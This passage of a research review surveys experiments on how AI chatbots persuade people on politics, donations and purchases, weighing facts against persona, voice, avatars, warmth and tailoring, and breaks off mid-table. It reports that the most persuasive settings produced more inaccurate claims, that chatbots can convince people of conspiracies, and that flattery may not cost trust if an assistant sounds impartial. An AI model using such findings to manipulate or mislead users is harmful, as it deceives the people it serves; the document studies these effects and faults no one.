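Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested the role of facts by removing them. In their first experiment, before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points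 out of 100, more than a typical political advertisement does. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing this did not prevent the effect.

In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), some participants talked to a model instructed to avoid facts. The table shows the average movement towards the candidate the model supported on the 0 to 100 scale.

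| Candidate the model supported | Ordinary prompt | No-facts prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Carney, Canada | 4.55 pp | 2.01 pp |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 5.15 pp | 2.51 pp |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 5.24 pp | 1.90 pp |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 5.17 pp | 0.40 pp |

Without facts, the models kept about a third of their persuasive effect on average, and the pro-Nawrocki model even moved his own supporters 3.29 percentage points towards his opponent. The prompts with and without facts both asked for a "positive, respectful" approach and told the model to begin by acknowledging the user's views. A courteous conversation with analogies and general praise for a candidate therefore moved people by less than 2 percentage points on average.

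However, the second prompt banned rationality, counterevidence and critical thinking as well as facts, and the model made fewer attempts to answer objections in advance. The two-thirds loss therefore reflects the removal of both reasoning and evidence.

An information prompt does not make every model more persuasive either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the exact prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues with 12,988 Americans and found no overall benefit. The prompt made some models slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

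### Accuracy

Claims in these conversations do not have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. With the information prompt, 62 per cent of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, and 29.7 per cent of their claims were inaccurate.

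False claims do not seem to explain why these settings make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. The settings probably lead to false claims because a model runs out of reliable ones when it has to produce many quickly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that the same power of argument can also spread false beliefs.

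### Tailoring, listening and rapport

Some techniques, such as personalization, are closer to what people mean by a personal manner. In these experiments, personalization meant giving the model information about the user, such as their age, party and reasons for their view. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, including training on personal data, and found an average gain in persuasion of 0.43 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64).

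Techniques based on listening did no better. *Deep canvassing*, in which the model draws out the user's views at length before it argues, was less persuasive than the basic prompt. Argyle and colleagues tested *motivational interviewing*, a counselling technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. They expected it to work best, but it was often the weakest of their four approaches and had no detectable effect on views about immigration. Both techniques take up turns that could have been used for arguments, so the results show that attentive questions are a poor substitute for content, but leave open whether attentiveness helps when the content stays the same.

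Lin and colleagues ran two further arms in Poland that come closer to testing this. In one, they instructed the model not to adapt its arguments or tone to the user, and it apparently also used less empathetic listening, storytelling and rapport-building. In the other, they used a much shorter prompt that did not ask for a "positive, respectful, and fact-based" approach. Under the ordinary prompt, users of the pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski models ended up 9.9 percentage points apart. The gap was 1.6 points smaller without tailoring and 1.8 points smaller with the short prompt, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

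These null results are imprecise, since the intervals run from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of nearly 3. The short prompt also changed the model's behaviour very little, apart from reducing its use of stories. Commercial chatbots are polite by default, so removing the word "respectful" from a prompt doesn't produce an impolite or impersonal system.

A chatbot can also persuade people while being less pleasant to talk to. In Walter's experiment, people enjoyed the chatbot more than the text or the human partner, but enjoyment did not predict opinion change once he accounted for learning and trust. In an earlier experiment with 811 people, he compared a chatbot that argued for a moderate position on aid to Ukraine with one that validated users' existing opinions. People enjoyed and trusted the arguing chatbot less, yet it moved them 0.39 points closer to the middle of a 7-point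 scale than the validating one did. The validating chatbot had instructions to leave opinions unchanged, so the result does not show that validation weakens an argument.

### Differences between commercial models

Companies give their assistants different characters, but differences in how persuasive the assistants are may have other causes. Chen and colleagues compared four models in August 2025. They report how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on its side, relative to a placebo group. These figures can't be compared with average shifts on a 0 to 100 attitude scale. The last two columns pool both issues.

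| Source of the argument | For in-state tuition for illegal immigrants | Against a $15 minimum wage | Basic prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 | – | – |

Every model was more persuasive than the campaign videos, but the videos lasted no more than a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words. The minimum-wage figure for video also comes from an earlier study, and Chen and colleagues adjusted that figure to match the new sample. Differences between models ranked next to each other are mostly about as large as the standard errors, which are 1.1 to 1.4 points. In a second experiment with 6,157 people and newer models, Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the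 least.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of character, because the models also differ in what they know, how much they write and which arguments they choose. The same problem applies to a comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues of two versions of GPT-4o of the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The gap must come from *post-training*, the stage at which developers shape how a model responds, which affects both manner and content. When given the information prompt, the newer version made far more claims than the older one, over 25 per conversation, and the prompt increased its persuasiveness more. Information therefore probably explains part of the gap, but the experiment can't show whether a more appealing manner also contributed.

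### Human experts against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models changed attitudes more than people did in text conversations about British policy, although a real human should have an advantage if seeming human adds persuasive power. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Relative to a control conversation, the AI moved attitudes by about 13 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for winners of a persuasion tournament and 8.3 for elite debaters. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average.

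The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the effect was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

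The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made its messages shorter and slower. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited its messages to 55 words and delayed them by 92 seconds, the AI did as well as the debaters (difference 0.0 pp, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but they found it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

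The AI became 4.2 percentage points less persuasive while seeming more human. Any persuasive benefit from seeming more human did not make up for the lost information. The experiment can't measure that benefit separately because speed, length, claims and apparent humanness all changed together.

The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation for the debaters, a 54 per cent increase, which implies that they still made only four or five. They therefore matched the slowed AI's persuasiveness with fewer than half as many claims. They may have chosen better claims or responded more closely to what their partner had written. Being human may also have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all conditions, the remaining difference between humans and AI was about 1 pp and not statistically significant.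 This is consistent with a small human advantage but not a large one.

The humans reported relying more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

In text conversations between strangers, then, a faster supply of arguments seems able to outweigh any persuasive advantage of being human. This makes a large direct persona effect less likely, since an assistant's name and friendly tone are weaker signals of humanity than an actual person. But the experiment tested how humans write, not the effect of *knowing* that one's partner is human. It also had no voices or faces, and no relationship between the two sides, which could matter because people may give a friend's political advice more weight than a debater's.

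The AI's advantage over humans shrank with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

### Why "facts matter most" does not mean "persona matters little"

These experiments give some support to the view that a persona hardly matters, but less than they first appear to.

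A strategy prompt changes the model's arguments, while a persona changes who appears to be making them. The storytelling prompt is a partial exception because it told the model to share personal experiences, but stories also take the place of evidence.

These experiments can't show how much civility contributed to persuasion, because all the arms used a fluent, courteous assistant and none used a rude or mechanical one. As Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive*, politeness and evidence topped the list of strategies that the models used in the American election experiment, and the prompt had asked for both. Vargiu and Nai conclude that "civility and facts still matter", but the experiments support only the claim about facts.

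A persona may also persuade people by keeping them in the conversation long enough to hear more information. If an assistant's friendly manner leads a voter to hear five more factual claims, and each claim causes a shift of 0.30 percentage points, the voter moves another 1.5 points. That gain would count toward the persona's total effect but not its direct effect. Experiments that pay participants tend to obscure this gain, because payment gives them a reason to keep talking that ordinary users lack.

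In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that specific evidence, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theories fell, but the experiment did not establish whether people responded to the arguments or to the fact that they came from an AI.

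*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a later experiment with 955 people, described the model as either an AI tool or a human expert, and separately varied whether it used a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced unfounded beliefs in every group, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

This experiment is better evidence against a large direct effect of tone than any comparison of strategy prompts, because it varied the tone while the task of rebutting the belief with evidence stayed the same. With about 480 people on each side of a comparison, it could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.18 SD, or less if earlier answers reduced the noise, but it could have missed smaller effects. The result may also not carry over to questions such as abortion or taxation, where people disagree about values and facts can settle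 less. What people believe about a source can matter in other settings, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports in its title.

### Political action

Nearly all these findings concern attitudes, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

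The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. These are too few data points to rule out a moderate link. Attitudes consistently changed more in conversations that taught people more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but there was no such relationship for signing.

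Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting people to act, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, leading them from small commitments to larger ones by 20.6, and a prompt that combined all the strategies by 23.7. Strategies may have worked differently for attitudes and action partly because different people responded. Attitudes changed mainly among those who did not yet support the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did and perhaps needed only a little encouragement.

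This weakens the case for ignoring persona when the aim is to get people to act. If facts don't get supporters to sign a petition, the main reason to expect a persona to add little no longer applies. Asking someone to commit is also a more social act than giving statistics, and a request may be harder to refuse when it seems to come from someone. This remains a hypothesis because the petition experiments, too, used only ordinary conversational assistants.

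The last of the experiments with human persuaders offers suggestive but mixed evidence. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Being human did not help the canvassers, even in fundraising, which is their profession. But participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, as well as more informative, so its manner may have contributed to its success. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave from a new bonus.

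## Whether human-likeness and perceived agency add influence

Claude's success at fundraising could have come from its arguments, its manner or both. Few experiments have measured their separate effects on a political outcome, and most of those have been small.

### Human-like and plain chatbots

In one of the few political tests, *Humanizing Chatbots for Political Campaigns*, Kim and Lee (2023) had 360 liberals and conservatives talk to a political chatbot that was either human-like or not. Those who talked to the human-like one reported higher voting intentions.

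The size of the advantage depended on the message. Participants received either desirability appeals, about why a goal is worth pursuing, or feasibility appeals, about how to achieve it. Desirability appeals worked better overall, but feasibility appeals worked better when they came from the plain chatbot. The pattern also differed between liberals and conservatives.

Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, found that giving a chatbot a persona did not increase donations. They told 76 students at an American university that they would enter a raffle for $10. A chatbot for an animal charity then asked how much of the $10 they would give. One version had a robot avatar, introduced itself as Benji, and said that it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. The other just said hello. A researcher in another room typed the replies from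 a fixed script, so both versions made the same arguments.

Benji did not raise more money than the nameless version, but about 82 per cent of participants gave the full $10, so the experiment had far more room to detect a fall in donations than a rise. Students rated Benji less favourably when the script relied on statistics, but the ratings did not differ detectably when the script told a story about a rescued cat. A chatbot that claims two years of service and a love of animals is hard to believe, so students may have been reacting to this backstory rather than to names and avatars in general.

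Benji may not even have seemed more human. Novozhilova and colleagues conclude that it did on one of their two measures, but the coefficient they report is negative, and the difference was not significant within either script.

Ratings of a chatbot are a poor guide to its influence. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight charity chatbots. Each chatbot combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive style, and emotional or rational reasoning. The overall personality had no detectable effect on donation decisions. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet they tended to give more. Across participants, though, trust and perceived competence predicted donations. A researcher who saw only that correlation would probably recommend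 a more trustworthy character, but the randomized comparison weakly favors the less trusted, pessimistic chatbots. All eight chatbots had a personality, so the experiment can't show whether having one matters.

### Matching manner to message

If people expect machines to be good with facts and poor with feelings, a plain chatbot should do best with statistics and a human-like one with stories. Two of these experiments loosely fit that idea. In Novozhilova and colleagues' experiment, students rated the plain chatbot that used statistics highest, and in Kim and Lee's, the plain chatbot did better with practical appeals.

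An advertising experiment only partly supports the matching idea. Yuan Sun, Jin Chen and S. Shyam Sundar ran the experiment online with 414 adults in January 2021, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations. The chatbots varied in interactivity, had a human-like or machine-like profile, and presented an advertisement either as a story or as product facts. Factual advertisements from less interactive, human-like chatbots produced the least positive attitudes, as that idea predicts. But stories told by interactive, machine-like chatbots produced the most positive attitudes. Stories also made people less aware that the advertiser was trying to persuade them, which may be why they worked even without a human-like narrator.

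### A large trial on everyday topics

A much larger trial varied how human-like the AI was in conversations that weren't about politics. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about subjects such as food. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

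The researchers varied two sets of cues separately. The design cues were a human name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and uneven response times and message lengths. Chatbots without these cues had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociability cues were warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. About 600 people got each combination. One group got only the design cues, which comes close to testing human-likeness apart from warmth.

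Both sets together raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale, and the design cues alone raised them by 0.20. Neither changed how competent, intelligent or conscious it seemed. Trust was measured with a game with real incentives, in which players decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The most and least human-like versions received almost identical amounts (a difference of 0.002 SD), and the data rule out a difference of more than 0.20 SD between any two versions.

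These results fit source credibility theory, since people have little reason to give a chatbot's claims more weight if a name and an informal tone do not make it seem more competent. But trusting a chatbot with points in a game is different from accepting its view of taxation. The conspiracy experiment with 955 people is closer to politics because it measured beliefs, and a human-like tone made no significant difference there either.

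People wrote more with the most human-like version, where engagement was 0.25 SD higher, but that version also wrote more itself, which may have encouraged longer replies. In a political conversation, higher engagement could raise the total effect of a persona.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasize differences between countries. Human-like cues increased self-reported trust in Brazil, for example, while the design cues alone reduced it in Japan. These estimates are fragile because each country had only about 100 people per version. The researchers also compared three human-like versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would come out significant by chance. They call the country results exploratory but still conclude, on weak evidence, that rules for human-like AI should vary with culture.

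### Whether the speaker seems to believe what it says

Users can regard a chatbot that sounds human as a program without opinions, so whether perceived agency adds influence is a separate question from whether human-likeness does. Listeners may give more weight to a view they believe the speaker holds than to one they think it is reciting. Under the persuasion knowledge model, however, they may discount a speaker that seems to have motives.

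People readily attribute convictions to machines. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, analysed answers from 231 American adults who had watched a one-minute speech for or against legalizing medical marijuana. The speaker was either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and both used the same script. The researchers told viewers that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Viewers then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

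| Speaker | After a speech in favour | After a speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5.52 | 3.89 | 1.63 |
| Robot | 5.78 | 2.56 | 3.22 |

Viewers inferred beliefs from the speech in both cases, but the gap was twice as large for the robot. They were also more confident that they knew the robot's beliefs. Telling viewers that the speaker had no choice did not significantly change these inferences. A notice that a company has set its assistant to argue for one side may therefore do little to stop users from treating the view as the assistant's own.

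That does not mean viewers thought Pepper had a mind. A person can recite an argument they disagree with, but a robot has no private opinion to hide. As Edwards and Edwards point out, viewers may have treated the robot's programming as its attitude. Similarly, a voter might say that Maya "believes in" rent control and mean only that Maya always argues for it.

The experiment did not measure persuasion. Viewers gave their own opinion only after the speech, and the researchers then excluded everyone who opposed legalization, which would have removed anyone persuaded by the speech against it. The ratings do suggest that viewers can think less of a robot when it appears to have a choice. They rated the robot 3.9 out of 7 when it had supposedly chosen to argue against legalization and 4.7 when it had no choice. Choice made no significant difference to ratings of the human speaker. Since everyone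 in the analysis favoured legalization, people may dislike a machine more when it appears to choose a view they reject.

Before their trial, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o. When asked to rate the chatbot, 75 per cent called it conscious, but fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness when asked to say in their own words what had made it seem human or not. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24 per cent) and its response speed (23 per cent). Many people may not have thought about consciousness until they were asked about it. In the later trial, human-like cues made the chatbot seem more human but not more conscious, so experiments that vary a chatbot's name and tone do not test the effect of perceived agency.

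Perceived agency should be highest when people think they are talking to a real person. In *Human or Not?* (Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues, 2025), 126 people exchanged messages with trained research assistants for 30 minutes about either a political or a casual topic. Some participants believed their partner was a bot, and others believed it was a human. Those who thought they had a human partner reported a better relationship with their partner and more interest in politics. The study did not measure changes of opinion, and because the chats were live, the research assistants' replies may have differed between the groups.

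A direct test would give all participants the same arguments and vary only whether the chatbot presents the view as its own or as one it has to defend. Existing evidence suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to seem sincere to persuade people. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and their opinions still shifted, though they might have shifted further if the AI had seemed sincere.

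### Voice

Unlike plain text, spoken assistants have a pitch, a pace and often an apparent gender. Their influence on politics is easy to demonstrate, but few experiments compare them with text.

OpenAI's early tests are now mostly of historical interest. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) measured hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in American states without close Senate races. Audio clips by the AI shifted these preferences 78 per cent as much as clips by humans, and spoken conversations with the AI shifted them 65 per cent as much as conversations with humans. A week later, the AI's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the model's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as marginally medium, but it tested voice and text with different methods, so the ratings do not show that speech is less persuasive.

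*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 British adults, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. A control group recorded their own views instead. The model had instructions to hold a position but not to persuade. When it maintained that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view on a 0–10 scale (9.6 percentage points, or about 0.36 SD). When it maintained that feminism had gone too far, they moved 0.38 points the other way. The larger shift is close to the 10 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for typed conversations, but the topics and instructions differed too much for a fair comparison.

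In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), typed and spoken conversations each changed beliefs more than control conversations did. But the spoken group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript as they talked.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, the largest voice experiment, had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt but were randomly assigned male- or female-sounding voices. The voice's apparent gender made no overall difference to persuasion. However, agents with female voices, unlike those with male voices, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. A feature of a persona can therefore matter for particular messages even if it has no average effect. Because the experiment only compared voices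 with each other, it cannot show whether speech is more influential than text.

Some voices may persuade people in a way that text can't. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* reports that researchers writing in the *Journal of Marketing Research* found voices more persuasive when they resembled the listener's own. A company could imitate a user's voice from a few seconds of speech, though the research was about marketing, not politics.

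*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial whose design could separate the effect of speech from that of personality. Researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT with text only, a voice with an emotionally distant, professional manner, or a voice with an engaging manner. Comparing text with the professional voice would show most of the effect of speech, and comparing the two voices would show the effect of personality. Participants used their version daily for 28 days but were asked about their emotional state, not their politics. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished.

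### Avatars

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four talking avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, simulated versions of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. All five chatbots had the same set of environmental facts. Participants chose between products on a mock shopping page at the start and again at the end.

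People who talked to any of the avatars chose more sustainable products than people who used the text chatbot. The avatars did not differ significantly from one another, so fame and a distinctive character had no detectable added effect. The closest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, which also had an ordinary, unnamed persona. However, the avatar also had a face and a voice, and its users spoke instead of typing.

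The text chatbot seems to have had almost no effect. The avatars' advantage over it (coefficients of 0.40 to 0.60) was nearly identical to their advantage over no conversation (0.40 to 0.61). The result therefore does not show how much an avatar would add to a text chatbot that already persuades people, as many political chatbots do.

The effect on attitudes was also weaker than the effect on shopping. Only the beluga group had significantly greener attitudes than people who had no conversation, and direct comparisons did not show that the beluga outperformed every other avatar. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also cite earlier studies with mixed results. In an immersive experiment, a visible body increased the sense of presence but did not reliably lead to healthier snack choices. In tests of Future You, a chatbot that plays the user's older self, text, voice and avatar versions had similar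 effects.

### How many people a persona experiment needs

Many of these experiments were too small to detect a persona effect of a realistic size. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Novozhilova and colleagues had about 38 people per version, enough to detect a difference of 0.64 SD. Kim and Lee had about 180, enough for 0.30 SD.

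*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.36 SD. A persona's added effect would have had to be nearly twice that large for the donation experiment to detect it.

Suppose instead that a persona makes such a conversation 20 per cent more persuasive. That would be a substantial gain, about half the gain Hackenburg and colleagues found when they replaced a fixed message with a conversation. It equals 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 15.7 / 0.072², or about 3,000 people per version.

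Adjusting for people's earlier answers multiplies the number needed per version by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their earlier and later answers. If r is 0.8, about 1,100 people per version are enough. The correlation was 0.94 in Frantzi and colleagues' control group, which would cut the number to about 350, but those people had not talked to an AI. Conversations change some people's answers more than others', which weakens the correlation, so 1,100 is the safer target.

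The table applies the formula to the main experiments, assuming equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers.

| What varied | People per side | Smallest difference detectable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, avatar and backstory | 38 | 0.64 SD | Donation |
| Belief that the partner is human | 63 | 0.50 SD | Relationship, political interest |
| Talking avatar or text | 96 | 0.40 SD | Product choice |
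| Human-like or plain political chatbot | 180 | 0.30 SD | Voting intention |
| Human-like or machine-like profile | 207 | 0.28 SD | Attitude to an advertisement |
| Design cues, sociability or both | 600 | 0.16 SD | Trust, engagement |
| Male or female voice | 2,150 | 0.09 SD | Political attitude |
| *A 20 per cent boost from a persona* | *3,000* | *0.07 SD* | *Political attitude* |

Small samples also make positive results less reliable. If the true effect were 0.072 SD, an experiment of Kim and Lee's size would have about a one in ten chance of detecting it. Any significant result would have to exceed 0.21 SD, nearly three times the true effect. Their finding is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it can't show how much human-likeness adds to a chatbot's influence.

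The results on matching manner to message are even less reliable, because testing whether a persona works better with one message than another means comparing differences between four smaller groups. With 360 people, Kim and Lee could reliably detect such a contrast only if it was at least about 0.6 SD. To detect whether that contrast differed between liberals and conservatives, they would have needed a difference of at least about 1.2 SD. The conflicting patterns across the political, charity and advertising experiments may be little more than noise.

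The larger trials gave the most reliable results. Human-like cues made little or no difference to average trust in everyday conversations, though they made people write more. A male or female voice made little overall difference to political persuasion. The avatar experiment was smaller, but all four avatars outperformed the text chatbot, so something about the avatars probably affected product choices.

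None of these large trials both varied human-likeness alone and measured political attitudes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues came closest by giving one group a chatbot with a name, an emoji and an informal tone without added warmth, but it discussed food rather than politics.

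## What warmth and a sense of relationship change

An assistant can be friendly without a name, a face or a voice. Yazan and colleagues tested friendliness on its own by changing an assistant's tone but not its arguments. Their 407 participants in the United Kingdom read about Harborview, a fictional city considering automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they answered both questions again.

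All four versions of the assistant used the same counterarguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Two versions had a warm tone and two had a neutral one. One warm version and one neutral version also tailored their explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might have read about flood sensors in terms of soil and watering.

### The plain assistant persuaded most

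The neutral, untailored assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. The table shows how many points of confidence separated the others from it, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 0 (baseline) | −7.1 |
| Warm tone | −7.2 | −3.0 |

The warm, tailored assistant was only about 3 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If the effects of warmth and tailoring had added up, the gap would have been 14.2 points. Warmth reduced persuasion by about 7 points without tailoring but increased it by about 4 points with tailoring. Averaged across both conditions, warmth reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, so an experiment that ignored tailoring would probably have found no effect of warmth.

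Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a user's background suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place coming from a neutral one. On its own, praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The experiment did not test these explanations, and it had too few participants to measure the effects precisely. It could reliably detect only standardized effects of at least 0.20 for each cue and 0.24 for the interaction. The estimates were 0.15 and 0.20, so the true effects may well be smaller than estimated.

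The experiment also defined warmth narrowly. The warm assistant opened with one of three greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question", and added emojis, but it did not sympathize with users or take an interest in their lives. Participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compared a polite assistant with one that also added compliments and emojis, and it does not show that a cold assistant would be more persuasive than a kind one.

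The tone made no detectable difference to decisions. Depending on the version they talked to, between 54 and 60 per cent of the participants who had first approved the budget then rejected it. The arguments, or simply the fact that an assistant was giving them, changed most of these decisions whether or not the assistant was friendly.

Compliments can also make an assistant's agreement look insincere. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) had 224 people use an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and less trustworthy, but made the neutral one seem more so. The experiment had only about 56 people per version and measured trust, not opinions, but it suggests that an assistant may be able to be more sycophantic without losing trust if it sounds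 impartial.

### Matching the user's style or situation

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used a different method to separate an AI's manner from the tailoring of its arguments. The 240 participants ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. Some versions of the AI matched their communication style to the user's personality, and some framed their arguments around the user's demographics and values. The recommendation and evidence were the same in every version.

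Matching the style did not reliably change rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Neither approach detectably affected how trustworthy, likeable or intelligent people found the AI.

The results for tailoring seem to conflict with those from Harborview, where tailoring alone reduced persuasion. This may be because the tailoring differed in relevance. Someone's values, such as how they weigh growth against risk, help determine which stock suits them. An analogy with gardening doesn't help anyone judge whether a flood budget is too large, and it added about 21 words to each answer. Style matching also differs from warmth, because a reserved user may get a reserved assistant. Still, in both experiments, changes in manner did less to persuade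 users than designers of friendly assistants might expect.

### Setting the dose of a relationship

Receiving compliments in a single conversation is very different from having a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of talking every weekday to a model that tries to form a relationship with the user.

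They controlled the model's behaviour with a *steering vector*. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, known as activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to these activations to push the model towards a certain kind of behaviour. Kirk and colleagues made theirs from thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If A stands for the activations and v for the vector, then

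steered activations = A + λv

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Relationship-seeking meant humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user, so it combined warmth with anthropomorphic cues. The same behaviour could be requested with an ordinary prompt, but users can persuade a prompted model to drop it. When simulated users asked a model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the scores of prompted models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. The scores of strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

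In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and the subject. Half the participants discussed their emotional and personal wellbeing, and the other half debated British policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (positive doses) with the relationship-avoiding ones (negative doses), averaged over both subjects.

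| Rating, 0 to 100 | Effect of relationship-seeking |
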